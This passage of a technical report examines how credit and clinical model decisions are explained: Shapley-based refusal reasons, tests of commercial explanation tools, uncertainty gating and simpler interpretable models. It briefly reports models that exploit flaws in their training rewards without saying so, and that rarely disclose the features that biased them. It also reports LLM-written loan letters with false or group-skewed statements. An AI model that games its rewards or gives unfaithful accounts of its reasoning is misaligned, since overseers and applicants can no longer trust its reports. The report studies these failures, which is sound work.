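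Making clinicians confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong is a more useful goal than trust. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment in which physicians received explanations written by a large language model with an AI's prediction. The explanations did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy, but the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were correct. A doctor who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can order another test or ask a colleague.

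## How are attributions turned into reasons for refusing credit?

A credit model produces a risk score, but a US lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons. To produce these reasons, the lender chooses which borrowers to compare the applicant with, computes attributions, combines related inputs into groups, ranks the groups and puts the top few into plain words. Each step can change the reasons the applicant receives.

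### From score to letter

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) work through a simulated case in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. The applicant has a credit history of more than 24 years, one account at least 90 days overdue, and a balance of $16,229 on credit lines with a combined limit of $30,809. The lender's model, a set of boosted trees, ranks the applicant among the riskiest 20%, and the lender refuses everyone in that group.

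The lender compares this applicant with 50 others who only just passed. The applicant's log-odds of default are on average 1.76 higher than theirs, so the odds are nearly six times as high. To explain the gap, the lender sorts the inputs into six groups, such as late payments and revolving credit (mainly credit cards). It then computes Shapley values as described earlier, but swaps whole groups instead of single inputs between the two records. With six groups, each comparison takes 64 runs of the model.

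Late payments contribute 1.87 to the gap and the length of the credit history contributes 0.40. The other four groups have small negative values, so they count in the applicant's favour. The letter would therefore give two reasons, perhaps worded as "serious delinquency" and "length of credit history".

The late-payment group includes how many accounts are 30, 60 and 90 days overdue and how recently the applicant fell behind, and the lender must judge which of these to mention. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, report that lenders often automate the choice of wording with a table that links inputs to standard phrases. A model may have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so reducing them to four phrases can lose a lot of information.

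The applicant's credit history was much longer than those of the people who passed, but the applicant would probably take "length of credit history" to mean that it was too short. The simulation's formula makes a long history riskier than a short one when someone is using much of their available credit, and the model had learned this. The reason is faithful to the model, but it would mislead almost anyone who read it because it leaves out the direction of the effect.

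### Two exact answers from two references

The earlier lending examples showed that the choice of reference can change the main reason for a refusal. This can happen even when inputs don't interact. Suppose a lender scores applicants by 2a + b, where a is how many months they have fallen behind on a loan and b is how many of their credit cards are close to the limit. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 2. An applicant with a = 1 and b = 3 scores 5, which is 3 points above the cutoff.

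| Reference | Its score | Points from the late loan | Points from the cards | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 2 | 2 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Late loan |
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 2 | 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Cards |

Both sets of attributions are exact, with no noise or sampling error. Requiring the reference to only just pass would not rule out either set, because both of these borrowers score exactly 2.

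Something similar happens to Sudjianto and Burakov's applicant. They originally compared the applicant with a random sample of 50 people who only just passed. They also tried the 50 people most similar to the applicant, as measured by the model's trees.

| Group of inputs | Random passing applicants | Most similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
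| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Recent credit applications | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |

People in the random sample used 53% of their credit limits on average, the same as the applicant, but only about half had any late payments. The similar applicants had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their limits. Compared with the similar applicants, the applicant stands out mainly for heavy borrowing, so the letter would give revolving credit as the main reason and would not mention the length of the credit history.

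Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. Switching to the similar applicants changed the main reason in 32% of all the simulated refusals. Replacing the model with the true formula, while keeping the references fixed, changed it in only about 7%. The model was very accurate, with an AUC of about 0.87, so its errors would probably matter more in real loan data with a weaker signal.

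The Shapley calculation works with any reference, so it cannot show which one is right. Lenders commonly use an imaginary applicant with the best or nearly the best value on every input. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) think typical values such as medians are more reasonable, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo. They also discuss using the nearest point at which the applicant would have passed. This would show the smallest sufficient change, but the point depends on a model estimated from limited data. Each applicant would also have a different reference, which may be hard to explain to customers.

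### Whole groups and single inputs

Sudjianto and Burakov replace whole groups of variables together to avoid some of the impossible combinations of values described earlier. For example, utilisation is the balance divided by the credit limit, so all three have to change together. The researchers did not check whether the combinations of different groups were realistic.

A lender might instead compute attributions for single inputs and add them up within each group, which can give a different answer. Suppose a late payment adds 1.5 percentage points to the predicted risk, and the combination of a high balance, a low limit and a late payment adds another 6. The reference borrower has none of these problems.

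If balance, limit and late payment are treated as single inputs, each receives 2 of the 6 points. The late payment has another 1.5 points, for a total of 3.5. Balance and limit together give revolving credit 4 points, so revolving credit is the main reason. If balance and limit are instead treated as one group, that group and the late payment receive 3 points each. The late payment's total is then 4.5, which makes it the main reason. The two methods always give the same totals when inputs interact only in pairs, but boosted trees and neural networks can learn interactions among three or more inputs.

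### Conditional weight of evidence

Sudjianto and Burakov mainly study a different question, which is how much a group of inputs reveals about an applicant's real risk. Traditional scorecards use weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a category's share of defaulters to its share of people who repaid. Everyone in the category gets the same value, so someone who uses 85% of their credit limit gets the same value whether they have a clean fifteen-year history or a two-year history with overdue accounts.

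Conditional weight of evidence depends on the rest of the applicant's record:

W = log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds of default given the record without this group

Suppose the default rate is 10% among people whose records match the applicant's on everything except revolving credit, and 20% among those who also match on revolving credit. Including revolving credit then raises the odds of default from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so W is log(2.25), or 0.81.

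For the applicant above, the true values were 2.01 for late payments, 1.05 for revolving credit and 0.04 for the length of the credit history. The length of the history therefore added almost no information about this person's risk once the lender knew the rest of the record, but one version of the letter would have given it as a reason. That letter could still be faithful to the model, because W describes how inputs relate to outcomes and so measures data alignment.

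Sudjianto and Burakov therefore do not offer W as a reason for refusal. W also cannot divide a score gap among the inputs, because its values need not add up to the gap. For example, if two inputs record the same late payment, each has a W of zero because the other makes it redundant.

Lenders would find W hard to measure. The best method in the simulation had a typical error of 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the group, but it relied on an accurate model. Lenders also usually see outcomes only for people they approved. Calculating W for a population approved under an earlier lending policy shifted the values for refused applicants by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for late payments, which is more than the true averages of 0.19 and 0.47.

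### Tests of commercial tools

Blattner and colleagues tested explanation tools that technology companies were selling to lenders, in a project run by the research organisation FinRegLab with Stanford researchers. They trained several models on US credit records from 2009 to 2017 and selected 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10% to treat as refused. They then used each of the tools, five from companies and four open-source, to identify the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal.

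Nobody knew the correct answers, so the researchers used indirect tests. They looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should usually refuse the other applicant too. They also changed the four inputs, generally for the better, and measured how often the model then approved the applicant. The table gives average results for the complex models, which had hundreds of inputs.

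| How the tool chose four inputs | Similar applicants approved | Refusals overturned | Inputs that two such tools shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest adverse SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 1.8 of 4 |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 of 4 |
| At random | 33% | 2% | – |

LIME was barely better than a random choice on these models, though it did much better on a simple logistic regression. SHAP also worked less well when a tool ranked inputs by the absolute size of their attributions. Such a ranking can include inputs that helped the applicant, which cannot be reasons for refusal.

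Even the best tools often selected different inputs for the same person. Blattner and colleagues suggest that much of this disagreement disappears when related inputs are grouped. But grouping by type of information raised the overlap between the SHAP tools only from 1.8 to about 2.3 of the four reasons. Grouping by type of loan raised it to 3.1, though with only four categories, some agreement was inevitable.

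The tests did not cover the letter itself, because the data provider had hidden the names of some inputs and the companies could not translate those inputs into reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov's later simulation has known correct answers, which these tests lacked, but it does not evaluate commercial products.

### Reasons and advice

Telling applicants what counted against them is often a poor substitute for advising them what to change, and vice versa. US rules require lenders to give reasons for a refusal, while the European ruling described earlier suggests telling people how a change in their data would have altered the result.

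In the 2a + b example, a lender using the first reference would give the late loan as the main reason for refusal. But if the applicant had never fallen behind, the score would still be 3 and the lender would still refuse. Bringing all three cards well below their limits would reduce the score to 2, which is low enough for approval. The best advice is therefore about the cards, the second reason on the letter. It is also more practical, because a late payment stays on the record for years.

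Advice on how to get approved can be just as misleading when it is given as the reason for refusal. An applicant with a = 1 and b = 1 scores 3, and would be approved after paying down the one card still near its limit. But compared with the first reference, who has two cards near the limit, this applicant's cards add 1 point to the score. A letter giving the cards as the reason for refusal would therefore be false, even though paying one down would be good advice.

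Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to find changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. For about 35% of applicants, the suggested changes had nothing in common with the four reasons the same company had given for the refusal. Two companies' suggestions for the same applicant usually didn't overlap either. Some of these inputs may have been closely related, but the researchers did not check.

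Good advice was scarce for complex models. On average, the tools' suggestions would have won approval for 80% of refused applicants under the logistic regression, but only 36% under boosted trees and 27% under the complex neural network. The most successful tool for boosted trees would have won approval for 98%, but it changed an average of 235 inputs per person. Some applicants were so far above the cutoff that no realistic plan could have got them approved within a year.

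Advice to applicants also has to take into account the actual effects of following it. An applicant might pay off a credit card by taking out a personal loan, which would lower one input and raise another. Jander, in *What's Wrong with Post-hoc XAI Methods for Loan Approval Systems?*, gives the example of a model that favours people with premium bank accounts. Opening such an account might improve an applicant's score, but it would not make them more likely to repay if the account is only a sign of wealth.

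### Letters written by language models

Some lenders may want a language model to turn SHAP values into readable prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 90% of non-experts found such narratives convincing. The narratives also helped them summarise decisions more accurately than SHAP plots alone. But *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns that these systems may give plausible explanations that do not match the model's logic.

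Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models on 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, jobs and education. Each prompt included the person's data, averages for people with favourable predictions, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. In one letter, a model told a German loan applicant that their requested 48-month repayment period was far longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. It then mentioned their bank balance and added that their credit history had worked in their favour. Credit history was among the three inputs, despite helping the applicant, because the researchers had ranked inputs by the absolute size of their SHAP values.

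The language models sometimes made plausible but false statements. Certain input values triggered these errors and were more common in some social groups, so those groups received less accurate letters. Using a more faithful language model removed this problem. When the prompt disclosed a protected attribute such as sex or age, the models also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively. Withholding the attribute mostly fixed this. The five models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were well behind the best available by late 2026, so newer models may make fewer errors.

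### When a language model makes the decision

Explanation is harder if a language model also assesses the application. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, that current methods cannot meet financial explanation rules for such systems. They point out that SHAP values become impossible to calculate exactly if every token (a word or part of a word) is a separate input, and that LIME's rankings change between runs, as they also do for ordinary credit models.

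The objection to SHAP is weaker if a lender treats each field of the loan file as one input, or groups the fields as Sudjianto and Burakov do. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) applies SHAP to language models that assess structured loan data, and *Shapley in Context* (2026) concludes that Shapley attributions can be used with confidence to interpret language models' outputs on financial text. Regulation B requires accurate reasons, not an exact Shapley calculation, so an approximation might be good enough if its errors are small compared with the gaps between the leading attributions.

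Guo and colleagues give stronger evidence against simply asking the model for its reasons. In experiments they cite, models mentioned the feature that had biased them in only one of 426 biased answers. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards mentioned this less than 2% of the time. These experiments did not involve credit decisions, but a lender would still need separate evidence before presenting a model's own account as accurate.

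The paper calls for either major advances in understanding language models or limits on where firms use them. It considers six counterarguments, including hybrid systems and regulation based on outcomes. A hybrid system might use a language model to extract facts from documents and a conventional model to make the decision. The lender could then explain the decision in the usual way, though it would still have to check the extracted facts. Regulators who focused on outcomes might instead judge a lender by its default rates and its treatment of different groups. That could reveal a bad model, but it would not help an applicant discover that the lender had refused them because of someone else's late payment.

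## Is an unstable explanation a sign of an unusable forecast?

*How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models* (Breeden, 2025) argues that lenders should check whether a model's forecast for an applicant is certain enough to use before trying to explain it. If the forecast is certain enough, a method such as LIME can explain it, and the explanation will be fairly stable. If it isn't, the lender should discard the forecast and decide with a simpler model, usually a logistic regression.

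*Why Explainability is Not the Problem in Machine Learning Risk* (Breeden, 2026) argues that the reliability of a linear credit score changes only slowly from one kind of applicant to the next, while a complex model may predict very well for some applicants and badly for others. It adds that most institutions do not measure how confident they can be in each prediction. If Breeden is right, a changing explanation is mostly a sign of a case in which the lender should not be using the model.

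### What the near-perfect correlations measure

Breeden tests the idea on four mathematical functions that stand in for trained models. One has waves, one ripples outwards from a centre, one resembles a small neural network, and one is made of straight pieces. At each of many random points, Breeden alters the inputs slightly and measures forecast uncertainty in two ways, by the spread of the function's outputs across the altered copies and by the error of a LIME-style linear fit to those outputs. The table gives the range, across the four functions, of the correlations between these two measures and three measures of instability.

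| Instability measure | Spread of outputs | Error of linear fit (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the slope | 0.996 to 0.9999 | −0.21 to 0.15 |
| Variation in the slope between nearby points | −0.19 to 0.15 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Overlap between lists of top inputs | 0.07 to 0.30 | −0.19 to 0.07 |

The near-perfect correlation in the top row follows from calculus. If each input changes by a small random amount with standard deviation s, then

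standard deviation of the output ≈ s × size of the slope

Breeden derives this formula and presents it as theoretical support, but it means that the two measures are the same quantity multiplied by a constant. They would therefore agree for any smooth function, however bad its forecasts were.

The size of the slope is also a poor measure of instability. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so its LIME coefficients never change, but a steeper linear model still counts as less stable by this measure. Of the two linear models compared earlier, the one with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 counts as ten times as unstable and uncertain as the one with 0.06 and 0.04. Yet retraining on a new sample would almost never change the order of the steeper model's inputs, while it would often reverse the order in the other model.

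The correlation between the variation in the slope and the error of the linear fit is more informative. Where a function bends sharply, a straight line fits badly and the slope varies, so LIME explanations probably change most there. However, a sharp bend can reflect a real pattern. If risk jumps once a borrower has missed three payments, a model that has learned this may predict well on both sides of the jump.

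Lists of top inputs matter most for a refusal letter, and their overlap was only weakly correlated with either kind of uncertainty. If uncertain forecasts had produced less consistent lists, the correlations would have been clearly negative.

### A smooth model of random outcomes

Neither uncertainty measure uses actual outcomes. Breeden calls the spread of outputs "conformal" uncertainty, but standard conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals by comparing a model's forecasts with known outcomes.

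A smooth model can therefore look certain even when outcomes are nearly random. If a well-calibrated model explains 0.4% of the variance of monthly share returns, the standard deviation of its forecasts is √0.004, or about 6%, of the standard deviation of returns. Small changes to the inputs would usually move a forecast by even less. The model could pass Breeden's check for almost every share while leaving 99.6% of the variance unexplained. A model that forecast the same return for every share would pass the check for all of them.

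Breeden's inputs are also independent of one another. Breeden acknowledges that correlation might change the results, and earlier sections showed that correlation is a major cause of unstable attributions. The four functions are far more curved than a typical credit model. Breeden chose them partly because common public datasets, such as US mortgage defaults, have too little curvature for an interesting test. If credit data has so little curvature, sharp bends probably cause only a small part of the instability researchers have found in credit models.

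### Too little data or too much noise

Whether a forecast is usable depends on the kind of uncertainty it has. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of default for each of two applicants, one who resembles 25 past borrowers and one who resembles 10,000. The two outcomes are equally uncertain, each with a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But the standard error of the estimated risk is √(0.16/25), or 8 percentage points, for the first applicant and only 0.4 points for the second.

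The uncertainty about whether a borrower with a 20% risk of default will default is aleatoric, and the uncertainty about whether the risk is really 20% is epistemic. Data on more borrowers reduce only the epistemic part. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that new inputs can sometimes reduce the aleatoric part, but a model with more inputs also needs more data.

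A lender can use the second forecast despite the noise. About 2,000 of 10,000 such borrowers will default, and the lender can set its interest rate accordingly. The first forecast is much less useful, because the true risk could plausibly be 5% or 35%.

A common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several models and compare their predictions. If p is one model's predicted risk and p̄ is the average over the models, then

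p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the terms on the right estimate its aleatoric and epistemic parts. If every model predicts 20%, the total of 0.16 is all aleatoric. If half predict 5% and half predict 35%, the average and the total stay the same, but 0.0225 of the total is epistemic. A lender who sees only the average can't tell these cases apart.

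This method misses any error that all the models share. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows that it tends to count such errors as noise in the data. For example, this report's formula for loan default gives a 25% risk to a borrower with a late payment and high utilisation. A linear model without the interaction would predict 23.5% if the four kinds of borrower are equally common. With 100,000 borrowers, retraining on new samples would typically move that prediction by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the models would agree closely on a figure that is 1.5 points too low.

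A simple fallback model can therefore look certain because it is too rigid to fit the data. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that uncertainty estimates can still be trusted locally if they are calibrated. In the example, the lender could find the error by checking how many of these borrowers defaulted.

### Uncertainty gating

Several researchers have proposed using epistemic uncertainty to decide which predictions to explain. In the method that Mikriukov and colleagues call gating, a program estimates this uncertainty before computing an explanation. If the uncertainty is high, the program either skips the explanation or uses a slower, more thorough method.

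To test whether this separates good explanations from bad ones, they added up to ten random inputs for every real one, retrained their models and computed SHAP values. The real inputs received a larger share of the weight in explanations of cases with low epistemic uncertainty than in explanations of highly uncertain cases.

This tests data alignment, not faithfulness, since the models may really use the random inputs in some cases. Part of the difference may also be arithmetic. If the random inputs receive 2 percentage points of attribution for everyone, the real inputs' share is 90% when they contribute 18 points but only 50% when they contribute 2.

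Mikriukov and colleagues also tested whether SHAP's explanations were faithful by replacing the inputs it ranked highest with typical values. Predictions with low epistemic uncertainty changed more, which they took as a sign that SHAP had found the inputs that mattered. But those predictions could also have changed more because they were more extreme to begin with.

Gating, which here meant keeping only the half of the cases with the lowest epistemic uncertainty, worked least well on noisy data. The researchers slightly altered the inputs and counted an explanation as stable if its ranking of inputs stayed similar (a Kendall's tau of at least 0.7). For random forests explained with SHAP, gating raised the share of stable explanations from about 88% to 100% on data about rice varieties. On wine ratings, which depend on tasters' opinions, it raised the share only from about 65% to 74% and discarded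 43% of the stable explanations. For a neural network explained with LIME, gating slightly reduced average stability on the wine data.

Mikriukov and colleagues think that noise in the wine data makes every case similarly uncertain, which leaves little difference in uncertainty for gating to use. They didn't test financial or clinical data, but the same problem could easily arise there.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, also reject explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high. They tested stability more directly than Breeden's slope does, by measuring how much SHAP values changed when the inputs changed slightly. Across ten real datasets and three ways of estimating aleatoric uncertainty, the correlation between that uncertainty and instability ranged from −0.31 to 0.68, with a median of about 0.27. The relationship is real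 but modest, and much weaker than the near-perfect ones on Breeden's functions.

One recommendation for cases with high aleatoric uncertainty is to replace SHAP with a comparison to the most similar training case that had a different outcome. Such a case is easy to find in noisy data, but the comparison may mean little. If two borrowers have identical files and only one defaults, the files contain no difference that could explain the default.

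### Ratings tested against share prices

Karaoglu and Gowda compared a reliability rating with what actually happened. Their program used news about a company to predict whether its shares would rise, fall or stay within their normal range over the next 1 to 31 days. It also rated the evidence for each prediction by counting warning signs, such as a gap in the period the articles covered or a prediction that would change if five or fewer articles were removed.

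On 192 test cases, the predictions were right 49.4% of the time when the evidence was rated high, 28.9% when it was medium and 26.3% when it was low. This supports part of Breeden's argument, since it suggests that a check on the forecast can identify predictions that deserve less trust. It is weaker evidence that the predictions with highly rated evidence were usable, because always predicting that the shares would stay within their normal range would have been right in 48.4% of all cases. The reported percentages imply that 41 of the 83 predictions in the high group were right, and one fewer would have put the group below that baseline.

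The rating may also partly reflect which outcome the program predicted. The paper's other scores imply that the program was right in 47 of the 88 cases (53%) where it predicted a normal-sized move, but in only 9 of the 70 (13%) where it predicted a fall. Trusting only the predictions of a normal-sized move, whatever their rating, would have worked slightly better than trusting only the highly rated predictions. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because it contains only eight companies and four starting dates, with six overlapping periods for each combination.

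### Good forecasts with unstable explanations

Explanations can vary even when a prediction is confident. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on the same prediction of 94% risk and got different main reasons. The model and its prediction were the same in every run, so the changes in the explanation were not evidence about whether the forecast was usable.

This finding is compatible with much of Breeden's argument. Breeden considers slight changes to an applicant's data, while Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on unchanged data. A predicted risk of 94% may also be highly uncertain in the epistemic sense. A lender could reasonably follow both recommendations by checking the forecast first and then rerunning the explanation. But the two views conflict over Breeden's claim that instability is "a minor concern" once a lender has dealt with the unpredictable cases.

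The model with coefficients of 0.06 and 0.04 is strong evidence against that claim, because the combined effect of its inputs is much easier to estimate than which input matters more. The forecast for someone who is high on both inputs would be good, but the main reason given for it could easily be wrong. An explanation can also be stable when the forecast is poor. In the hospital study described earlier, SHAP ranked the same input first in every bootstrap sample, although the simplified version of the model predicted barely better than guessing. An unstable explanation is therefore a reason to check the forecast against actual outcomes, but not enough to show that the forecast is bad.

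### When someone has to decide

A lender that discards a forecast still has to answer the applicant within 30 days under Regulation B. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action*, the lender can approve the application, refuse it, make a counteroffer or send a notice that the application is incomplete. Breeden accepts that regulators may not allow forecast uncertainty as a reason for refusal. If they don't allow it, the lender would have to approve some applicants whose risk it can't estimate well, or keep using a simpler model.

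Lenders can cite some kinds of missing information as a reason for refusing credit. The sample refusal form in Regulation B, reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes "insufficient number of credit references provided". That describes a problem with the applicant's file, which the applicant may be able to fix. If the lender wrote instead that its models disagreed, the applicant would learn much less, and the explanation might not count as a specific reason.

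A lender can also ask for more information. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that if an applicant doesn't respond to a notice of incompleteness in time, the lender has met its notification duties. But under the CFPB's official interpretation, a lender that had enough information to decide and refused the loan cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason. Asking for missing documents also doesn't help when an application is complete but unlike any the lender has seen before.

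The fallback model avoids some of these problems, since the lender can decide every case and take its reasons from the simpler model. But Breeden does not test whether the fallback predicts better in the cases where the complex model is uncertain, and it probably won't if the uncertainty comes from noise. Breeden also warns that a logistic regression that sorts continuous inputs into bands has the same trouble at the edges of the bands, which would rule out many traditional scorecards.

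Switching between models also creates a new boundary. Suppose the complex model puts an applicant's risk at 25%, the fallback puts it at 18%, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. If a small change in the applicant's data pushes the uncertainty just over the limit, the lender switches to the fallback and approves an applicant it would have refused. People with thin credit files would probably go to the fallback more often. Blattner and Nelson's study of US credit scores suggests that many of them would be minority or low-income applicants, so a less accurate fallback could harm those groups in particular.

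Hospitals have more room to defer, because a clinician can order another test or keep a patient under observation. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes that a model should abstain only when it has too little data to support a reliable decision, whereas older methods abstain when the outcome itself is noisy. The newer rule makes more sense if the clinician who must then decide has only the same record as the model, since rereading the record can't remove the noise. If the clinician can also examine the patient, deferring may help whether the problem is too little data or a noisy outcome.

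## Would a simpler model remove the need for post-hoc explanation?

A lender that switches to logistic regression when its complex model is uncertain could use logistic regression for every applicant. The lender would then need no separate explanation method, because the model's weights would show how it reached each score. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and that accurate ones probably exist in most fields.

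### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin points out that a completely faithful explanation of a model would be the model itself, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and nobody can be sure which applicants those are.

This objection applies more to methods that imitate a model, such as LIME, than to SHAP. An exact Shapley value isn't wrong, but it leaves out most of what the model would do. In the earlier lending example, anyone could work out from the formula that the applicant would have qualified without the late payment, but the attributions of 0.13 and 0.07 did not show this.

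Rudin also rejects, at least for tables of meaningful inputs, the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by reading its models to find mistakes in the data and then correcting those mistakes. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model, which won a prize and was at least as accurate as the black boxes.

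Complicated models also give people more chances to enter data wrongly. COMPAS, a commercial score used in US bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 factors. If staff enter each factor incorrectly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 5% for a model with five factors.

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data, to explain why accurate simple models might be common. If the data are limited enough that this set includes many different models, at least one of them is probably simple. This is plausible but not certain, since a large set could contain only complicated models.

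### How noise could favour simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, develop this idea for yes-or-no predictions. They study the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models of a given type that belong to the Rashomon set. Their argument has four steps.

The first step is that noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases, and noise then flips each outcome with probability ρ, which is below one half. The new error rate is

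e′ = e + ρ(1 − 2e)

and the variance of the errors, counting 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, is e′(1 − e′). If e is 10% and ρ is 20%, the error rate rises to 26% and the variance from 0.09 to 0.19.

The second step is that more variable errors make accuracy on the training data a worse guide to accuracy on new cases. Take the models whose true error rates are close to the lowest possible, and call their number R. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of their true error rates exceeds its training error rate by more than

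(2 / 3n) × log(R/δ) + √[(2σ² / n) × log(R/δ)]

where n is the number of training cases and σ² is the largest variance of the errors among these models. In the example above, the noise would increase the second term by about 46%.

Third, an analyst notices the gap through cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on cases left out of its training, and switches to a simpler type of model. Fourth, a larger share of these simpler models are good, because adding a level to a decision tree creates many more bad trees than good ones.

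| Step | What Semenova and colleagues prove | What they observe |
|---|---|---|
| Noise makes errors more variable | True for random flips and some other kinds of noise in the outcome | – |
| Variable errors widen the gap between training and new data | The upper limit on the gap rises | The gap grew with noise on four datasets |
| Analysts choose simpler models | Nothing, since this is about people's behaviour | Cross-validation chose shallower trees on the same four datasets |
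| Simpler types of model have a higher Rashomon ratio | True for decision trees under certain assumptions | True for trees on 14 datasets and linear models on six |

The last proof assumes that every leaf, or endpoint, of every good tree classifies many more training cases correctly than incorrectly. With 5,000 cases and a tolerance of one percentage point, each leaf would need at least 50 more correct cases than incorrect ones. Semenova and colleagues consider this typical in practice, but small leaves in noisy data could easily fall short.

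A higher ratio also doesn't mean more good models. If 10% of 1,000 simple models are good, there are 100 good ones, but if 0.1% of a million complex models are good, there are 1,000. In a separate experiment that did count good models, researchers flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets while considering only trees of a fixed depth, and the number of good trees generally rose. The formula above suggests why. Flipping 20% of outcomes would raise error rates of 10% and 12% to 26% and 27.2%, shrinking the gap from 2 percentage points to 1.2, so a model that was clearly worse before could now fall within the tolerance.

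None of this proves that a simple model will match the best complex one on a particular dataset, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that noise forces users to simplify even if a complex process produced the data, because a complex model would overfit. But the risk of overfitting shrinks with more data, so a large lender may be able to use a complex model despite the noise.

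### What a user can read off a simple model

Banks have long used scorecards. The lender sorts each input into bands and gives each band its weight of evidence, described earlier. As Sudjianto and Burakov explain, a logistic regression then multiplies each value by its input's coefficient.

For example, suppose that 30% of defaulters but only 10% of borrowers who repaid have utilisation above 80%. The weight of evidence for that band is log(3), or 1.10, and with a coefficient of 0.8 the band adds 0.88 to an applicant's log-odds of default. If 20% of defaulters and 40% of borrowers who repaid have utilisation below 30%, that band subtracts 0.55. A reader can see that moving from the high band to the low one would cut the predicted odds of default by a factor of about four, whatever the values of the other variables.

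Sparse logistic regression uses only a few inputs, sometimes with whole-number points that a doctor can add up at the bedside. Rudin describes a program that chooses the points by minimising

prediction error + λ × number of inputs used

where each input's points must be a whole number from −10 to 10. A larger λ gives a shorter list. One of the program's scores predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It has five items, each worth 1 or −1 point, and a total of 0 means a risk of 27%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73%.

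Additive models replace fixed points with curves:

log-odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A user can plot each curve and see, for example, how the prediction changes across the full age range. Explainable boosting machines are additive models that learn the curves from many small decision trees, each using one input. They can also include a few interactions between pairs of inputs, which users can view as heat maps. The readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues belongs to the same family and was about as accurate as random forests and boosted trees.

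Working in log-odds can also make an interaction unnecessary. In the lending example, the four kinds of borrower have risks of 5%, 9%, 15% and 25%, and the formula needed an interaction term to produce them. But a late payment adds about 1.21 to the log-odds of default whether utilisation is high or low, and high utilisation adds about 0.63 with or without a late payment. A logistic regression with those two coefficients and no interaction term reproduces all four risks to within about 0.1 percentage points.

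### Accuracy in medicine

In 2019 the evidence suggested that hospitals could use simple models without losing accuracy. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examined 71 clinical studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared machine learning with logistic regression. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, there was no average difference in AUC. In the other 137, machine learning's advantage was equivalent to raising an AUC from 0.75 to about 0.81. A common problem was that researchers had chosen a model's settings using the data they later tested it on.

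Those studies mostly used single decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and small neural networks, so they do not show how well current models perform. Even for these older methods, the fair comparisons could not rule out a modest difference: if logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, the 95% interval for the AUC of machine learning would be about 0.71 to 0.78.

More recent medical results are mixed. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, logistic regression had the highest discrimination of the main models, though the others were close. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 (range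 0.78 to 0.87). Machine-learning models averaged 0.81 but varied more (0.65 to 0.98), perhaps because many overfitted small datasets.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that logistic regression often does well on patient records because the datasets tend to be noisy and fairly small, with few inputs and mostly simple relationships. They cite a study in which random forests could need more than 20 times as many events per input as logistic regression to perform stably.

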